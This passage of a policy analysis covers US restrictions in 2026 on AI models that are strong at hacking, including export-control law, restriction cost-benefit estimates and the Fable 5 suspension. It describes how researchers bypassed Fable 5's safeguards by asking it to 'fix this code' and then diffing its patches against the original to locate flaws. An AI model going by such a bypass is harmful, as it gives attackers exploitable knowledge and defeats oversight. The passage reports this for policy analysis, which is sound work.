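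Better software therefore seems to weaken a restriction most against attackers with money and experts. Against ordinary attackers, the restriction may work until a capable open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's tests without a jailbreak, so the rival reading supports restrictions on Mythos 5 less now than it did in June.

Riegler and colleagues' other experiment concerns the evidence that might prompt a restriction. They made 225 automated jailbreak attempts on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. AI judges counted 60.9 per cent of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40 per cent of those on Claude as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers counted as successful and found usable harmful content in 45.8 per cent of all the attempts on GPT-4o, but in none of those on Claude. The judges had often counted Claude's refusals as successes.

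Only one person checked the answers, and that person did not record each decision, but three automated graders using a different standard also found GPT-4o more harmful. A government that restricted Claude because of the 40 per cent figure would have prevented none of the harm this experiment tested for.

### How many months a restriction buys

The best estimate from the 2026 comparisons is that open-weight models roughly match a leading closed model's hacking ability about five months after its release, with a plausible range of four to seven months. A restriction delays attackers by that long only if it starts on the day of release and they can't get similar help from a rival company's model. If they can, the delay may be only a few weeks. The June suspension lasted only 18 days.

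Defenders may have longer to prepare before open-weight models match the most advanced closed models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and no open-weight model has yet solved Zero Energy as Astra did. Martin reports that the UK's NCSC expects open-weight models to reach today's best closed capabilities in 2027. With a five-month lag, they would match Astra in early February, but nobody has enough data on jumps of this size to predict the date with confidence.

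### What defenders lose

The June suspension also took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter arguing the defenders' case. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

The suspension also gave competitors a selling point. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers to use open-weight models. If customers follow this advice, later restrictions on US models will affect fewer people, and more AI use will happen where developers can't monitor it.

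Vetted access avoids some of this damage. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's trusted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. But organisations outside the programme still miss out. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools. This argument helps Z.ai promote its model, but small teams do have less chance of joining a programme designed around big companies.

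### When a delay helps

Finding flaws early helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed others without the ledger showing it, but the backlog still suggests that defenders needed people to fix flaws more than they needed to find new ones.

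Defenders don't need to fix every flaw equally quickly. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of known flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, so attackers would be exploiting around 1,400 of them. Defenders could prevent a lot of harm by fixing those first, if they could predict which ones they were. But if the share stays the same while the total doubles, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws. Models that make exploits easier to develop could also raise the share.

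Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a while, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model built attacks that worked on six recent releases, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. An attack that could read files on a visitor's computer cost about $1,000 in computing. Delaying a model therefore helps only if patches reach users' machines in time.

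A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the harm would be spread evenly over a year and an equally capable open-weight model arrives after *m* months. Until then, attackers could still do a share *s* of the harm with other tools. Let *h* be the share of the harm after month *m* that defenders prevent by using the delay to install patches they wouldn't otherwise have installed in time. Then

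*e = (m ÷ 12) × (1 − s) + (1 − m ÷ 12) × h*

The first part is the harm prevented while the restriction works, and the second is the harm prevented afterwards. The table uses a five-month delay and the earlier hypothetical example, in which a serious attack costs $50 billion and the restriction costs $1 billion.

| Harm attackers could still do with other tools (*s*) | Later harm prevented by patching (*h*) | Share of the year's harm prevented (*e*) | Probability needed to justify restricting |
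|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 21% | about 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% | about 5% |
| 90% | none | 4% | 48% |
| 90% | 30% | 22% | about 9% |

When attackers have good substitutes for the restricted model, almost all of the benefit comes from patching. Without patching, a restriction would be worthwhile only if the probability of a serious attack were nearly 50 per cent, whereas with patching it could be justified at about 9 per cent. But if the restriction also takes the model away from the people writing patches, *h* will probably be smaller and *C* larger.

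### What governments can still control after publication

Export controls do little to restrict copies of a model that are already public, and US export rules have generally exempted published technology. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still work at points in the supply chain that attackers or developers can't easily avoid.

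The strongest point of control is the developer, just before publication. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Most organisations need much more than two weeks to patch their systems, but the US government has no authority to make a Chinese company wait longer.

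In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities automatically, according to InternetUA. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reported that the draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. The proposal therefore seems unlikely to affect models like GLM-5.3 that anyone can already download.

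The United States can make it harder for Chinese developers to get the advanced chips they need to train future models. Just Security argues that chip controls may buy time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI, because researchers around the world can adapt and improve open-weight models. They could delay the next model, but they can't remove a capability that is already public.

Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware, which many attackers would have to rent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would clarify when US export controls apply to foreigners using American computers remotely. Cloud companies would have to do more to check who their customers are. The bill is mainly a response to organisations that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy, but the same checks could make it harder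 for attackers to run a stolen or open-weight model without leaving evidence.

These checks would work best for the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it needs far less hardware and is easier to run privately. A company that knows who a customer is may not know what the customer is doing with its computers, and attackers can rent computers from companies in other countries.

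A government could also ban people from using an open-weight model. The United States debated a ban over the summer and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Businesses and security teams would mostly obey such a ban, but criminals who already had a copy could ignore it. The US has direct authority over American developers of open-weight models, such as Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Raschka found Ergo about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, so stopping Amazon from releasing Ergo would probably have denied attackers very little.

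## Decisions without a published rule: Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Between April and July 2026, the US government intervened in the release of four American models without publishing a rule on when it would do so. Officials handled each case separately, mostly through phone calls, private letters and negotiation. If they used their discretion consistently, it should be possible to find a common reason behind their decisions.

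### What officials did

In April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview but issued no order. An official cited the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing power. The shortage had nothing to do with danger, and more servers would have solved it. Anthropic couldn't tell from these reasons how many organisations the White House would accept, or which ones.

In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the US government, AISI and private testers helped it look for ways around Fable's safeguards. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the newsletter writer thezvi understood Anthropic's position to be that it had told the government about the release beforehand and heard no objection.

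Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered its own foreign employees too. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

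Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which was probably what officials wanted. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Amodei told Lutnick on a call that evening that barring foreigners meant the company couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, officials barred foreigners so that a law covering only exports would get the models withdrawn for everyone. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies, and the administration refused.

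On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the chance of the model reaching the wrong people, and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that he did not address Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, though only for users the government had approved.

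Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported jailbreak. The company had also promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. It isn't clear whether the classifier would have been enough to get the requirement withdrawn without these promises.

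OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial relief for Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI released it first to a small group of partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that there were about 20 and that the government had approved each by name. Techopedia reported that Lutnick had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, because such limits keep the best tools from defenders and others who need them.

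The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then did more tests. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which OpenAI scheduled for two days later (*Scoop*, 2026). Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* noted that the authorities had not publicly confirmed the approval.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on 13 June. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks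 said the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, only after that refusal, and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

Sacks wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said his account was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is secondhand.

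Anthropic had given its own version the evening before, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had watched a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass. It said the government had offered only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak. If governments withdrew a model over every such finding, the company argued, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

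Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, gave the fullest description of the technique after Anthropic asked her to review the Amazon researchers' report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues, but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the patches. According to Moussouris, some of the flaws in the code were publicly known and the researchers had planted the others.

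An attacker could make the same request for somebody else's program, then compare the original code with Fable's repaired version to see roughly where the flaws had been. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the jailbreak also let Fable write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that this had happened for one flaw. It added that every other model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

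These results support Anthropic's account of what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated, although Anthropic did the testing. They don't settle what else the technique could do. Sacks complained that the barrier had failed, and a trick that gets a harmless request past a barrier might also get a dangerous one past it. thezvi, who considers the government's case baseless, proposes an experiment to test this. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has exploited but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could not. One group of people would try to exploit the software using Fable 5 and the "fix this code" request, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, but the comparisons in its June post cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

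The two sides disagree about *e*, the share of harm that a restriction prevents. If the technique gave attackers only what they could get from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable prevented almost none of the harm, but if it gave them Mythos's abilities, the suspension might have prevented a good deal of it.

They also leave different impressions of how much choice Anthropic had. Its statement doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. thezvi believes that the company refused such a request, and that it should have taken Fable down while it argued its case. But by the same account, officials first objected on the Friday itself and gave 90 minutes' notice. That is enough time to switch off a model but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, so withdrawing Fable was probably the only way to comply.

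Moussouris thought the fault could not meaningfully be fixed and any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right. The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### What the public doesn't know

Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. A White House official told WIRED that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary about Fable's vulnerabilities. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable. It matters whether Amazon found the jailbreak in routine testing or officials went looking for one.

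Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give Anthropic. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and The Verge later reported that Semafor's story confused the June dispute with an earlier incident.

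At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reported in June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. These accounts could both be true if CAISI tested the old safeguards only after the letter, or if officials were more worried about what the model could do without safeguards. Nobody outside the government can tell whether either explanation is right without seeing the evaluation.

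Some people suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration viewed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have made matters worse. Sacks rejected any link to the earlier disputes. None of this proves retaliation, but officials had published no standard to cite in their defence.

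### How the export-control letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Kessler's bureau administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check the list to see whether they need a licence.

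An "is informed" letter is quicker. The bureau privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters often come before a public rule. No earlier letter had been as broad as the one to Anthropic.

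The order could reach people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a German colleague may have exported it to Germany. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

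Lutnick cited two powers. One comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia, Venezuela or another listed country. Applications for such a licence face a presumption of denial.

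Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives this finding some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement applied equally to users in Canada and Russia. The definition of military-intelligence end use is also narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing items on the US munitions list and certain other military goods, in support of an armed service's intelligence organisation. Lutnick didn't say which such use the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

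The other power is in 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Under subsection (a), the President leads a process in which several departments identify technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period. Under (b)(1), the Commerce Secretary can then control the technologies "identified" in this way, including through interim controls, such as telling a person that they need a licence.

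On a plain reading, the identification comes before the letter. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard and what would persuade it to restore access.

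At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve "is informed" letters. That would explain why those departments didn't approve the letter, but not how the two models came to count as identified technologies.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

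Fable 5's weights stay on the server when people use it, so critics of the order doubt that Anthropic exports anything. The federal regulation *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user sees none of the model's weights, architecture or code. It adds that potential access alone is not a release, as the bureau explained in 2016.

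Commerce's past advice also favours the critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, and that providers didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that people use on an American server without downloading it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked this authority.

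Commerce has arguments on its side. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet that definition. If Fable wrote a working exploit for a foreign user, the exploit itself might be the export. The 2014 opinion allows for this, because the bureau wrote that technology might be exported even when software is not. Both opinions concerned customers who were processing their own data, whereas a model can give people information they never had.

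But this argument justifies controlling only dangerous answers. A foreigner who asks Fable to translate a letter receives no controlled technology. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access gradually transfers the model to them. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

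Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But controlling only the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users, and might even keep out researchers who could fix a faulty safeguard. The government's legal position is thus strongest where a restriction would do least to stop an outside attacker. The underlying difficulty, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that access to a capability crosses the border, but possession of a technology does not.

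Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from government control. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export regulations as lacking that protection. But Section 4817 bars Commerce from using its powers under that section to control anything the sanctions provision describes, so the argument may also apply to the June order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit, which removed the company's most urgent reason for suing.

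### What rule would have produced these decisions

One way to test whether officials were consistent is to propose a rule and check whether it would have led to the same decisions. The table applies three rules to Fable 5, to GPT-5.6, and to GPT-5.5, which stayed on the market throughout.

| Candidate rule | Fable 5: suspended, then restored | GPT-5.5: left alone | GPT-5.6: delayed, then cleared |
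|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model if anyone jailbreaks it | Explains the suspension but not the return | Fails if GPT-5.5 has even a narrow jailbreak | Fails, since officials cited no jailbreak |
| Restrict a model if it is more capable than existing ones | Fails on timing | Works in June, but doubtful in April | Can explain the delay |
| Restrict a model if its developer refuses to fix a reported fault | Works if Sacks is right | Works, with no known refusal | Fails, since OpenAI cooperated |

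A rule against any jailbreak would catch almost every model. Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and the new classifier on Fable 5 doesn't stop the Amazon technique every time. The rule would also favour developers with weaker safeguards, because a model that answers without a jailbreak wouldn't violate it. GPT-5.5, for example, found the same flaws without a bypass. Officials could narrow the rule to jailbreaks that let a model do something other models can't, but Fable 5 would then have stayed on sale if Anthropic's evidence is right.

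A capability rule fits Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, since each was among the best models for hacking. It does not easily explain the timing of the restriction on Fable 5, whose underlying abilities were the same on 9 June, when it went on sale, on 12 June, when Lutnick restricted it, and on 30 June, when he lifted the restriction. GPT-5.5 also fits the rule poorly, because it was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview in April, when the White House was resisting wider access to Mythos Preview.

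For GPT-5.6, the answer depends on what counts as an existing model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. The model had found flaws in two browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. These results would not put it above Mythos 5, but on 26 June it was probably ahead of anything the general public could use, because Fable 5 was switched off. Fable 5's return on 1 July raised the standard for comparison, which could explain why officials cleared GPT-5.6 a week later, but the same rule can't explain why they let Fable 5 back.

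A rule of intervening when a developer refuses to fix a fault best explains the Fable 5 decision. According to Sacks, officials acted when Anthropic refused to fix the problem and relented when it had done so. But the rule doesn't explain why Lutnick also suspended Mythos 5, since the fault was in Fable's safeguards and Mythos 5 was already limited to trusted partners. The rule fails more clearly for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had shown the government the model before launch and did as officials asked, but still had to wait.

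More of the cases fit a looser rule, under which developers need officials' agreement before they give many people access to a leading model. This rule explains the April objection, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's return after a negotiation. It doesn't explain GPT-5.5, or why officials apparently let Fable 5 go on sale initially. They may have adopted the rule only after the shock of 12 June. In any case, a developer couldn't use it to plan a release, because it doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy the officials.

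### What discretion gained and cost

Officials could reasonably reply that they had no finished process to follow. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 only ten days before the June letter, and its voluntary review was not due to start until the end of July, according to thezvi. Discretion let them act within a day of learning about the jailbreak, then readmit the users they trusted most and lift the restriction once satisfied, all within 18 days. A detailed rule written in 2025 would probably not have covered a safeguard that failed when someone asked a model to repair code.

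Acting quickly helped less if the danger was as small as Anthropic's tests suggest. Lutnick suspended the models before Commerce reviewed the evidence with Anthropic, so defenders lost access while the two sides worked out what the jailbreak could do. Companies may also hesitate to report faults in a partner's model if a report can lead to a worldwide shutdown.

At the hearing, Rep. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the executive order's supposedly voluntary pathway. Rep. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

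Commerce could have published criteria without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once the bureau knows which technical features of a model are concerning, it could list them under 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know which of their models needed a licence. The bureau would still have to persuade a court that letting someone use a model remotely is an export.

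## Rules, standards and discretion in the US review of new models

By August 2026 US officials had a written framework for reviewing new models, which they had lacked in June when they suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a framework limits officials only to the extent that it settles their decisions in advance, and lawyers have long argued about how much a law should settle.

### Three ways to write a restriction

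*Rules versus Standards*, a 1992 article by the law professor Louis Kaplow, sets out two basic ways to write a law. With a rule, lawmakers decide beforehand what people may do, for example by banning driving faster than 55 miles an hour. With a standard, they name the aim and leave its application until later. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a police officer or judge has to decide afterwards whether 60 was excessive on a wet road. Discretion leaves both the aim and the application to an official.

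Each could govern the release of a model that is good at hacking:

- Rule: a developer must wait 30 days before releasing any model that takes over a small test network in at least three of ten attempts.
- Standard: a developer may not release a model that gives attackers substantial new help unless its safeguards are adequate.
- Discretion: the Commerce Secretary may stop any release.

| | Rule | Standard | Discretion |
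|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, if developers can run the test themselves | Moderate, and better once officials have published reasons for several decisions | Low |
| Cost | High to write and update, low to apply | Low to write, high to apply, since each case needs evidence and argument | Low to write, but developers pay in delay and lobbying |
| Ease of evasion | Easy for a developer that can aim just below the line | Harder, since officials can look past a test score | Hard by engineering, easier by influence |
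| Fit to new cases | Poor | Good | Good if the officials are competent |
| Exposure to favouritism | Low once the rule exists, though companies may lobby over where the line falls | Some | High |

Kaplow mainly compared how much work rules and standards take. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it, so a rule saves work when the same question comes up often. Only a few frontier models appear each year, which seems to favour a standard, but developers have to ask whether a model will be restricted much more often than officials have to answer. They have to ask when they plan a training run, update a model or loosen a safeguard, and a wrong guess can be expensive.

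Rules also produce odd results when the measurement is noisy. The example rule would have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro, which took over AISI's small test network in three of ten attempts, but not Mythos 5, which did so in two. An official applying the standard could treat the two models alike, or treat them differently because only one had working safeguards.

### What the executive order settles

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. Developers who take part then give the government access to a covered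 model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and they help the government choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

The wording is ambiguous on two important points. The word "classified" applies to the benchmarking process. Axios has reported that the threshold is classified too, but officials could publish the threshold without publishing the tests behind it. The sentence giving the NSA director the power to make "such a determination" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both.

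The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that nobody outside would catch the director's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Those centres depend for money on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI companies, so they would be better able to resist pressure from a developer than from the director.

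Developers take part voluntarily, but their models may be designated without their consent. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that nothing in the order requires the director to wait for a developer's request before designating a model. Developers receive assessments only "as appropriate", and section 5(c) gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. A company that never asked for a review could therefore have its model designated and have no remedy under the order.

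### What the 30 days count down to

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that under the order, the 30 days run until a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. Press reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), for example, refers to access "up to 30 days before release".

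Suppose a developer wants to release a model to trusted partners on 1 November and to the public on 1 December. The government's access could begin on 2 October, 60 days before the public launch. The order does not guarantee the December date, because it sets no limit on how long the model may be restricted to partners. Just Security notes that the government and a developer could even agree never to release the model more widely.

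An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, and President Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later. The companies won a shorter access period, but the order doesn't cap the total wait.

It also leaves open what happens on day 31, whether officials have found nothing or have found a serious danger and want more time. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) that the GPT-5.6 case left undefined when the clock starts, what justifies an extension, and what follows when time runs out. De Mooy wants a model to go ahead at the end of a fixed period unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That would stop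 reviews from dragging on, but it would also reward a developer for being slow to hand over what the testers need, unless the clock stopped while they waited.

### How a threshold can leave officials free

A numerical threshold works as a binding rule only if developers can see it and crossing it has a definite consequence. Suppose the NSA's threshold is a score of 70 on its classified tests. A developer that has never seen the tests can't tell whether its model will score 50 or 90. If a model scores 65 and officials are still worried about it, they could lower the threshold to 60 without anyone outside noticing.

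Suppose the threshold stays at 70 and a model scores 75. The order settles the model's designation, but Section 3 doesn't require any particular action to follow. The developer may decline to hand the model over. If it agrees, officials may want access for two days or for thirty, and the partners may then have exclusive access for a week or for six months. Publishing the threshold would help developers predict the designation, but they still wouldn't know how it would affect their release date.

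The choice of partners is left even more to discretion. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had approved access in early August, and there were no published criteria for joining them. A hospital that wanted early access to a model to check its own software couldn't find out what it would have to prove. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Officials would still have to judge individual applications, but they would apply a standard that an unsuccessful applicant could use to argue against a rejection.

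### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics on the right and the left say that developers now need a licence in all but name. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, predicted this when the president signed the order. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, he argued that the suspension of Fable 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 had proved him right. He complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration.

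In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argues that the administration's actions together let it decide what standards a model must meet, who gets the model early and when the public gets it, though Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence. Conner accepts that an administration may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

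The administration's answer is in clause 3(c), which disclaims any mandatory licence. The June export controls did not legally contradict that clause, although Conner calls them a stark contradiction. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves departments' powers under other laws. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under export law while the review stayed voluntary. The clause is much less reassuring as a result, since a developer that declines the review may still face an order under another law.

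The government also has influence as a customer. Tillipman describes how an agency buying software could rate suppliers higher if their models had gone through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services. It began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually became law. The review could also affect a company with no federal contracts if its model runs inside a product that a contractor sells to the government.

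The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the US government's leadership for GPT-5.6, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Waiting for it suggests that the company didn't feel free to release the model without one. But Altman also wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from a partnership that can keep smaller rivals out, so they may be cooperating as much from self-interest as from fear. The clearest test would be a leading American developer refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, but none is publicly known to have tried since the framework was finished.

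The current system may be worse for developers in some ways than a formal licence, which would normally come with published conditions, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. De Mooy notes that companies have these rights in pharmaceuticals, aviation and export control. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the framework keeps the criteria and reasoning behind decisions from the public.

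Hidden criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a competitor that the president's family has invested in release its own. There is no evidence that either has happened. But even officials who treated everyone fairly would have trouble proving it, because outsiders have no criteria to check their decisions against.

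### Who has seen the framework

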